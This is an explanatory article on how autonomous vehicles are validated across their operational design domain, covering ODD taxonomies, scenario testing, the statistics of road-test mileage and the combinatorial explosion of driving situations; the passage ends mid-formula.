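# Validating autonomous vehicles across their operational design domain, and why road testing alone cannot do it

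## What an operational design domain is and what it means to validate one

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as the kinds of road, the speeds, the weather and the hours of the day, make up its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a robotaxi company might run its cars only on the streets of one city, and a lorry maker might run its lorries only on motorways. Validating the system means showing that the vehicle is safe enough throughout its ODD. Driving on public roads and counting crashes cannot show this alone, because dangerous events are rare and the conditions combine in so many ways. Developers therefore also use scenario tests, simulation, track tests, formal proof and the records of vehicles already in service.

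Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers whose standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels based on the "dynamic driving task". The international edition, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines that task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. At Level 0 the human performs the whole driving task. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole task, and SAE uses the term ADS only for these levels. A Level 3 system still needs a person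 ready to take over on request, a Level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits. The levels apply to individual features, so one car may have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

### Writing an ODD down

SAE defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition, which the standards association ASAM quotes in full, covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, along with any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

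A small ODD might be city streets in the United States with a speed limit of 30 mph or less, in the daytime, when it is sunny or cloudy. That description is easy to understand but too vague to test against, because it leaves unclear whether the ODD includes dusk or a wet street under a clearing sky. Standards bodies have published taxonomies to remove this kind of doubt. In Britain, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats SAE's definition and refers the reader to PAS 1883, a specification that lists the attributes an ODD can have. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), uses that taxonomy, adds rules for writing an ODD definition, and divides every ODD into three branches.

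| Branch | What ISO lists under it | The 30 mph city ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable areas, junctions, permanent and temporary structures | US city streets, limit 30 mph or less |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Daytime, sunny or cloudy |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Nothing stated |

The blank in the last row is a defect, and its severity depends on whether the definition is restrictive or permissive. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a restrictive definition includes only what the author lists, while a permissive one includes everything the author does not exclude. The example therefore includes pedestrians, cyclists and even horse riders if it is permissive, but if it is restrictive it leaves out all of them, and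 the ADS may drive on hardly any city streets.

Broad terms carry a similar risk, because under ISO's rules, naming a high-level attribute includes everything beneath it. "City streets" with no further detail covers roundabouts, bus lanes, blurred lane markings and temporary roadworks. A developer whose system can handle only light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour, has to specify the ODD in that much detail. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. ISO also allows time limits on conditions, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes.

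Prose of this kind is hard to use in a simulator. ASAM has therefore drawn up a concept for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs that a computer can read, search and check tests against. Skoglund and colleagues show what a machine-readable ODD can look like in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template for the ISO taxonomy accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and speed limits between 0 and 30. A value outside these ranges produces an error before anyone runs a test. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so whoever writes the ODD has to choose one.

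ASAM distinguishes two kinds of completeness in an ODD file. An author can classify every attribute in the taxonomy as inside or outside the ODD, and a good format requires this. The file can still miss conditions, because the taxonomy itself can never be exhaustive, a point ASAM takes from PAS 1883. Someone who writes "sunny or cloudy", for example, was probably not thinking of low sun straight down an avenue or steam from a manhole cover.

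### What happens at the edge

Conditions in a city can fall outside a vehicle's ODD. ISO separates the ODD, which is a specification of the system, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions of the place where the vehicle will work, and from the "current operational domain", the conditions around it at this moment. If a company deploys the 30 mph system in Chicago, the target operational domain includes night and snow. The company can keep its cars in the depot after dark, but rain may still start while they are out in the afternoon.

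Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle operates safely within the conditions, they may have to narrow them further.

J3016 calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The "fallback" is the response that brings the vehicle to that condition or hands the driving back to a person. A Level 3 system may keep driving for at least several seconds after asking a person to take over. A Level 4 system has to carry out the fallback without human help. In J3016's example, a driverless car suffers a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks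 and summons assistance. Where there is no shoulder, the car may have to stop in its lane, which is much less safe on a busy street. ISO also allows a system to switch to a degraded mode, for instance by driving more slowly, instead of stopping.

An automated vehicle can respond to leaving its ODD only if it detects that it is leaving or has left. For example, a car whose ODD excludes rain won't begin a safe stop if its software still classifies the weather as cloudy. ISO therefore calls for objective boundaries that the vehicle can compare with its sensor measurements, and for enough warning of an approaching boundary to act on it. A vehicle has plenty of warning of dusk but very little of a fog bank. Departures are hardest to detect when they involve a condition missing from the ODD taxonomy, because the software has no variable to check.

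Validation also has to cover behaviour at and beyond the ODD's boundary. J3016 allows an ADS to operate briefly outside its ODD while it performs the fallback, so the developer of a car limited to fair weather has to show that the car can pull over safely in heavy rain. ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the right response may be not to engage.

### Scenarios, from words to numbers

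An ODD lists conditions, but a test needs events. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, argue that this is a serious gap, because an ODD defines where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and combine each with ODD conditions to produce families of tests. They organise the conditions using a scheme from the PEGASUS research project, which has six layers (road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environment, and digital information) where ISO has three branches.

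A scenario is a short sequence of driving events in a described setting. ISO lists several levels of detail for scenarios, and three matter most for testing. A functional scenario is written in words. For the 30 mph ODD, it might read, "On a two-lane city street in daylight, a slower car in the next lane moves into the ADS's lane a short way ahead."

A logical scenario gives a range for every quantity. The ADS travels at 15 to 30 mph and the other car at 10 to 30 mph. The gap between them is 15 to 150 feet when the other car crosses the line, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds.

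A scenario can be run as a test only once it is concrete, with one value fixed in each range. For example, the ADS might be travelling at 28 mph and the other car at 20 mph, with a 30-foot gap and a 3-second lane change. The gap closes at about 12 feet per second, so the cars collide after roughly two and a half seconds if neither changes speed. With a 100-foot gap and the other values unchanged, the ADS has eight and a half seconds. Both tests share the same functional and logical scenarios, but passing the easier one is weak evidence that the ADS would pass the harder one.

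### Known and unknown hazards

A car can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works to specification but the software behind it fails to pick out a white van against a bright sky. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the older standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, known as functional safety, and that ISO 21448 extends the analysis to systems that work as built but are still not good enough for the road, known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

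Under that standard, according to Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, a scenario is hazardous if it contains conditions that turn a weakness of the system into behaviour that could cause harm. The standard also divides scenarios by whether the developers know of them, which makes four groups. The cut-in can supply an imaginary case for each:

- **Known and not hazardous:** the cut-in at 100 feet, which the ADS handles in every test.
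- **Known and hazardous:** the same cut-in with low sun behind the other car, where engineers have seen the ADS brake late.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** a cut-in by a pickup with a long ladder over its tailgate. The ADS measures the gap to the tailgate, and nobody has thought to try it.
- **Unknown and not hazardous:** the countless variations that no one has tried and that the ADS would handle well.

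Engineers reduce the two hazardous groups in different ways. They can deal with the low sun by improving the software or by excluding those hours from the ODD, but they have to discover the ladder scenario before they can address it. Because a hazard depends on the system as well as the scene, a software update can make a previously harmless scenario hazardous.

Birkemeyer and Schaefer draw two requirements from the standard. A set of test scenarios must sufficiently cover what can occur in the ODD, and it must help minimise hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones. They complain that the standard gives no detail on how to do either, or on how a test engineer could tell a good set from a bad one. They reviewed 150 articles and found no method that met both requirements. Some methods spread tests across the space of scenarios, while others search for failures in a particular system. A more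 basic difficulty is that a developer can count the known hazards but not the unknown ones, so any claim that few unknown hazards remain must rest on indirect evidence.

### Two claims that validation has to support

The claim that a vehicle is safe across its ODD has two parts. The first is that its crashes per mile, over all the driving it will do in its ODD, stay below some benchmark, usually the human rate. The United Nations regulation of 2026 sets a similar standard, requiring automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The second part is that no important part of the ODD has gone untested.

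A little arithmetic shows how they relate. Divide the ODD into n kinds of situation. Let pᵢ be the share of miles that falls in situation i, and rᵢ the crash rate there. The overall rate is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The rate claim concerns only the sum R, while the coverage claim concerns the individual terms and whether each has been examined.

A low overall crash rate can hide a high rate in one part of the operational design domain. Suppose the 30 mph system crashes half as often as human drivers on 99% of its miles and ten times as often on the remaining 1%, which are streets beside schools at closing time. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.6 of the human rate, so it passes the rate test comfortably despite the danger to schoolchildren. If the test fleet never drove those streets at that hour, the measured rate would be 0.5 of the human rate, and the testers would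 have no reason to suspect a problem.

Testing every condition in an ODD does not establish how often a system will fail in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image recognition program that identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy; another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Both have covered every category, but a customer in Germany, where there are three dogs for every four cats, would see 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that tests of such systems must be representative of the ODD as well as complete, and objects to methods that pick combinations of conditions efficiently but ignore how often each one occurs. The mix matters in the same way for driving, so the pass rate on a test list made up half of cut-ins and half of empty streets is not a crash rate.

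Testing each situation only a few times adds to the problem. An ADS that fails once in every thousand encounters with each of a hundred situations would have a very poor record on the road. Yet if each situation is tested once, coverage is complete and the ADS has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of passing all hundred tests.

A developer who knew every pᵢ and every rᵢ could support both claims, but each source of evidence is weak on one of the two quantities. Ordinary driving samples situations in their true proportions but supplies almost no data on a situation that arises once in ten million miles. Scenario tests can stage that situation on demand, but someone still has to estimate how often it occurs. A situation missing from the list, like the pickup with the ladder, has neither a pᵢ nor an rᵢ.

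## How many miles road testing would need

The most direct way to check a vehicle's crash rate is to drive it on public roads and count its crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles this would take. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven itself for about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes. Human drivers set a demanding benchmark. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death every 92 million miles.

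### Driving without a death

Let F be the chance that a vehicle has a fatal crash in any one mile. Its chance of completing the mile without one is R = 1 − F. If F stays constant and the miles are independent, its chance of completing n miles without a fatal crash is Rⁿ.

A tester wants n to be so large that a vehicle no better than a human driver would probably not get through it. At a confidence level C, that vehicle should have a chance of only 1 − C of finishing without a death:

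Rⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human benchmark, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or −2.996. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A test of 92 million miles, the average distance human drivers cover between deaths, is too short, because a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 37% chance of completing it without a death. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) contains a general proof that if a system has an accident with probability p, a test on 1/p samples cannot reliably tell it from one that never has accidents. The same paper gives 30 million miles as the distance needed to show that a vehicle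 matches human drivers, which looks far too low. At the 2013 death rate, a vehicle with human-level safety would cover that distance without a death about 72% of the time.

The required distance also depends on the confidence level and the target. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a higher human rate, 1.42 per 100 million miles, but requires the vehicle to halve that rate. It then doubles the resulting distance as a safety factor, which gives 844 million miles.

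ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems that work as built, uses almost the same calculation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out its stopping distance as

τ = −ln(α) / A

where A is the acceptable rate of harm and α is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. Since ln(R) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, this is the failure-free bound in different letters.

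The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. The developer divides the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between such collisions in human driving. A safety factor can make the target stricter. The test car then drives the distance τ and fails if it brakes unintentionally even once. In Betschinske and colleagues' version of the test, the developer cannot extend the drive after a failure, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If the failure is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and start again.

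The standard's example uses 67% confidence. At that level, a test against the human death rate would require about 102 million miles, and one in three systems with a true death rate exactly equal to the human rate would pass.

### Measuring a rate and beating one

The failure-free distance is a minimum, because a large fleet will eventually be involved in deaths. If it has x deaths in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. Random variation in a count of rare, independent events is roughly √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side of the count. As a proportion of x, that margin is 1.96/√x. To bring it down to 20%, the testers need

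x = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. A safer fleet would need even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

Regulators may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is lower than the human one. Suppose that the fleet's true death rate, λ₁, is 20% below the human rate, λ₀, which makes it 0.872 per 100 million miles. The testers accept a 5% risk of declaring the fleet safer when it is not, and want an 80% chance of recognising that it is safer when it is. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test. The normal distribution supplies a multiplier for each requirement, 1.645 and 0.842, and Kalra and Paddock combine them as follows:

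n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The result is 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. Dropping the second multiplier cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but then the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. For a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

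Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same calculations give much shorter distances:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
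| Rate 20% below the human one, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top right-hand figure is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires 1.6 million miles without a single crash, and Google's cars had 11 in 1.3 million. The crash figures in the lower two rows are more realistic, and a large test fleet could drive that many miles. But a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate, because a system could avoid most minor collisions in city traffic and still misjudge the rare high-speed situations that kill people.

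Kalra and Paddock treat the human rates as known and fixed, which makes their distances too short. Drivers do not report every crash, and allowing for this raises the injury rate to about 103 per 100 million miles and the crash rate to 382. The death rate has also changed over time, falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an early estimate of 0.99, which would lengthen the failure-free test from 275 to 303 million miles.

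### When the system is much safer than human drivers

Developers usually hope for far more than a 20% improvement, and a larger difference is easier to detect. Replacing λ₁ with (1 − A)λ₀, where A is the fractional improvement, turns the last formula into

n = ((1 − A) / A²) × 567 million miles

For a 20% reduction in the death rate (A = 0.2), the fraction is 20 and the required distance is 11.3 billion miles. For a 50% reduction, the fraction is 2 and the distance is 1.1 billion miles. For an 80% reduction, the fraction is 0.3125 and the distance is 177 million miles.

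That last figure, 177 million miles, cannot be right, because it is less than the 275 million miles needed even if nobody dies. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 14% chance of driving 177 million miles without a death, which is above the 5% that the standard allows.

The mistake comes from using the normal distribution for very small counts. Kalra and Paddock themselves restrict the approximation to cases where testers expect more than 30 events. Over 177 million miles, a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have an average of 0.39 deaths.

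The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives an exact answer. The testers first choose the largest number of deaths, k, that they will allow. They then find the distance at which a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer deaths:

P(X ≤ k) = e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

The expected number of deaths for a human-level fleet over n miles is m, so n = m / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). The remaining step is to check how often the safer fleet would pass.

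| Deaths allowed | m | Miles | Chance that a fleet with an 80% lower death rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 87% |

Only the last row reaches 80% power. Over 578 million miles, the safer fleet would have an expected 1.26 deaths, and its chance of having two or fewer is e⁻¹·²⁶ × (1 + 1.26 + 0.79), or 87%. The correct distance is about 580 million miles, more than three times the approximate figure. For the 20% improvement, with around a hundred expected deaths, the same correction only raises the distance from 11 billion miles to about 13 billion.

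A very safe system therefore needs less than one-twentieth as much testing, but 580 million miles would still take the hundred cars 26 years. The top row also shows that even a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would fail a zero-failure rule 45% of the time.

### What the formulas take for granted

All these distances assume that the test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive later. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that test miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human fleet in the comparison. A test can easily break this condition, even by accident. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of miles on empty roads, where nobody challenges the system's decisions. Suppose that half of a 275-million-mile test is on empty roads and that the vehicle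 will do almost no such driving in service. Only about 137 million miles are then relevant, and the confidence falls from 95% to 78%.

Leaving out a dangerous condition, like the school streets at closing time, is worse, because miles driven elsewhere give no upper bound on the death rate there. A developer can instead send the cars to difficult places on purpose, but then the raw failure rate will overstate the rate in ordinary use and will need reweighting, as in importance sampling in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case that justified a specific cut in road mileage this way. A road route has so many relevant features that it is hard to say how much more demanding it is than ordinary driving.

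The formulas also assume that the vehicle does not change. In practice, developers fix the faults that road tests reveal, and the fixed software is a different system from the one that drove the miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that every update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates the earlier experience. If each weekly update reset the count to zero, the hundred cars would drive only about 420,000 miles on each version. Even with no deaths, those miles would give only 0.5% confidence that the version meets the human benchmark. Completing the failure-free test within the week would take about 65,000 cars driving nonstop.

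Resetting the mileage count to zero is probably too strict for a small correction to, say, the indicator lights, but small updates are not necessarily harmless. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own. It adds that developers probably cannot carry confidence over from an earlier version of a machine-learning component, because they cannot explain how the model reaches its outputs.

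Road tests also miss some crashes because a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when a crash seems likely. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, tried to account for these missing crashes. Their data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained safety drivers and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. For each takeover, they ran the same version of the software in simulation from the moment before the safety driver intervened. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, they also modelled how that person would have reacted.

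The record contained 18 actual contacts, many of them minor, and the simulations added 29 more. Counting only the actual contacts would have understated the rate by a factor of 2.6. If safety drivers prevented fatal crashes in the same proportion, a fleet would need about 720 million miles without a death to support the claim that otherwise takes 275 million. The proportion for fatal crashes is unknown, and none of the 47 contacts would have been expected to cause severe injuries.

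Testers cannot solve this by counting every takeover as a crash, because the simulation produced no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that a safe outcome after an intervention does not show that the intervention was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on how they model other road users.

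Estimates of the miles needed also assume that each mile is an independent test. A car that drives the same commuter route a thousand times has not had a thousand separate chances to reveal a fault. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), even a small doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence that failure-free driving can give.

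These objections don't make road testing sufficient, since most of them increase the required distance. Koopman described the RAND paper as dated in his post, but Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that its questions and calculations were not dated. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system in unchanging conditions, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage would be too small even under ideal conditions, its claim to have proved safety is certainly too optimistic.

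### Starting from what developers already know

Developers test and analyse an autonomous vehicle for years before it covers its first million miles, but Kalra and Paddock use only the driving as evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes the earlier work through Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior degree of confidence and updates it with each mile.

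An assessor could choose a prior that gives the desired answer. The method therefore requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle's death rate is at most a hundredth of that of human drivers. It then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. Under that prior, the vehicle is either exactly 100 times as safe as human drivers or very slightly less safe than they are.

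The opening odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the safer possibility, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Driving without a death therefore has to multiply the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes

ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

where the divisor is the difference between the two death rates. That is a quarter of the RAND distance. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, needs to multiply them by 171, and so requires 476 million miles.

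The saving therefore depends on having good reasons for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could be based on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. It still seems hard to justify believing that a new vehicle is probably 100 times as safe as a human driver before it has been on the road. The saving also disappears once deaths occur. In one comparison with 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the RAND method needs 5 billion.

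The same approach can give partial credit for miles driven in another city or with earlier software. Suppose a vehicle has completed its 69 million miles in City A, and the company wants to move it to City B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the vehicle than A, the vehicle needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, the vehicle needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% certainty it needs 170 million.

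Surprisingly, the last figure is higher than the mileage the vehicle originally needed in City A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong independent grounds for confidence in A, but for B has only the weaker belief that the vehicle is probably no less safe there. The same arithmetic applies when a developer is fairly sure that a software update has not made the vehicle more dangerous.

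Later work also gives old evidence only modest value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider how much a vehicle's driving in autumn and winter implies about spring and summer. In their example, difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no worse, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. Giving old evidence partial credit is still better than the usual practice, which the paper criticises, of either reusing it in full or throwing it all away.

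The problem of demonstrating very low accident rates through testing predates self-driving cars. Strigini traces the argument to a 1993 paper he wrote with Bev Littlewood about airliners. Flying an aircraft for as long as any test programme allowed would add almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence that the probability of an accident was below one in a billion per hour.

### Ways of shortening the test

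Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance that ISO 21448 would require. The benefit of each method depends on the system and on what its developers can prove about it, so the review does not propose a single replacement test or give an overall reduction.

One method shortens the test by counting dangerous behaviour rather than the harm it sometimes causes. Suppose that only one unintended braking in 50 leads to a collision. The acceptable rate of unintended braking is then 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test is 50 times shorter. In general, the acceptable rate of a behaviour is the acceptable rate of harm divided by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm. The method depends on a good estimate of that probability, which may vary with how the system drives.

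Another method splits the dangerous behaviour into a trigger and a response. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian only when there is a pedestrian to detect, so

rate of missed pedestrians = rate of encounters × chance of a miss per encounter

Encounters are common, so the developer can soon measure their rate in ordinary driving and estimate the chance of a miss separately, perhaps with a different kind of test. The chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence support a combined claim at 95%. Redundancy offers a similar gain. If two sensing systems fail independently, each can meet a much less demanding target, because both have to fail at once to cause harm. But heavy rain may impair both, which would make the calculation too optimistic.

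Some methods change the statistics instead. Sequential testing lets engineers check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. This helps when a few failures occur, but does little to shorten a failure-free test. To shorten the test below the standard distance at 99% confidence, testers would have to accept that it could reject an adequately safe system more than 92% of the time. Extreme value analysis is more promising. It fits a curve to near misses, which are much more common than crashes, and extrapolates to crashes. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, it needed much less driving to produce crash rates consistent with traffic statistics, although the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss.

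The easiest way to reduce the required distance is to accept a lower confidence level. Going from 99% to 67% confidence cuts the distance by a factor of about four, but lets more unsafe systems pass. The reviewers warn that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

The review concludes that none of the ten methods has both broad acceptance and fully worked-out rules, and that nothing it found can fully replace road testing. According to the review, a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much road driving as a current Level 2 system, while the usual calculation for higher levels gives a distance nobody could drive.

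### Using a larger fleet

The 400-year and 500-year figures depend on a fleet of only a hundred cars, which Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected to in the 2025 mailing-list discussion. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day at 25 mph, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo alone had driven over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, so the small Google fleet of 2016 is no longer a good guide to what a company can manage.

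Strigini answered that Jones was describing a different problem, because a regulator deciding whether to allow mass operation cannot use the record of 100,000 cars already operating. Aviation authorities can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether its rate will also be low.

A company can reduce this problem by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet's safe record supports a cautious prediction of its safety over a limited further distance. The company expands only as far as the prediction allows, and further safe driving supports a stronger prediction. The public is still exposed to vehicles with an unproven death rate, but only to a few at first. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot programmes before widespread use, with regulators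 reviewing and changing the rules as evidence comes in.

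## Why the number of possible driving situations defeats exhaustive testing

Even if test miles were free and a developer could stage any situation on demand, the ODD would contain too many situations to test them all. An ODD with 20 attributes (weather, road type, traffic density and so on) and four possible values for each has 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A car that spent one minute on each, day and night, would need about 2 million years.

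A million simulators running in parallel would get through the list in about two years. But ten more attributes would make the list about a million times longer, and the same simulators would then need about two million years. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *ComOpT* that N attributes with only two values each give 2ᴺ combinations, so each new one doubles the list.

Twenty attributes is also a low count. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues modelled the scenarios relevant to adaptive cruise control, which only adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Their model has 193 features, including 31 adjustable quantities with three ranges each. If every test had to set all 31, those quantities alone would give 3³¹ combinations, or about 618 trillion.

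### Continuous quantities, other road users and time

Speeds and distances can take far more than four values. The logical scenario for the city-street cut-in has ranges for the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the duration of the lane change. With steps of 1 mph, 5 feet and half a second, those ranges give 16 × 21 × 28 × 9, or 84,672 concrete scenarios. Halving every step raises the number to nearly 1.2 million.

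Testers cannot easily tell how fine the steps between test values should be. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that a representative speed for a straight road is not a representative speed for a sharp bend, so no fixed set of values suits every scene. They made 50 faulty versions of a cruise control program and compared how well sets of 80 tests detected them. Some sets used one expert-chosen value for each range, and others drew a new value from the range for each test. The sets that drew new values detected significantly more of the faulty versions. So values that the experts had grouped together were not interchangeable, at least for this function.

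Other road users multiply the count. Adding a second car with its own speed, gap and lane change raises the number of possible cut-ins from 84,672 to 448 million, or about 850 years of one-minute tests. A third car raises it to 2.4 trillion, so this single logical scenario has more combinations than the whole 20-attribute ODD.

The order of events matters too. A cyclist who swerves before the car cuts in presents a different problem from one who swerves afterwards. Five events can happen in 120 orders, and the intervals between them can also vary. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes testing every combination of values as feasible for simple systems but infeasible for higher levels of automation, even in simulation.

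### The curse of dimensionality and the curse of rarity

The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the "curse of dimensionality", where each quantity that can vary is a dimension. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the standard result. To work out a function of d quantities to within an error ε by testing points on a grid, one needs on the order of

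(1/ε)ᵈ

tests. If ε is 0.1, two quantities need about 100 tests and 20 quantities need about 10²⁰.

Even this formula assumes that a small change in the conditions can change the result only by a limited amount. Without such a limit, no grid of tests is fine enough to rule out a failure between two tests that the system passed.

Neural networks can solve some problems that have many dimensions. They classify images of 224 by 224 pixels well, even though each image has about 50,000 dimensions. They also play Go at a superhuman level, and Go has too many positions to list. In both cases, the networks have plenty of examples from which to learn patterns that hold across many inputs.

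Driving provides many examples of ordinary traffic but very few of the events that kill people. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" and treat it as a separate problem from the number of dimensions. A machine that fails at random once in a billion uses has no dimensions to explore, yet measuring its failure rate would take billions of uses. Recognising cats in photographs involves thousands of dimensions, but examples are easy to find.

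Rarity hampers learning as well as testing. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves its results on average over a batch of examples. If only a fraction ρ of the examples contains anything useful about dangerous events, the others mostly add noise to that average. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the useful ones

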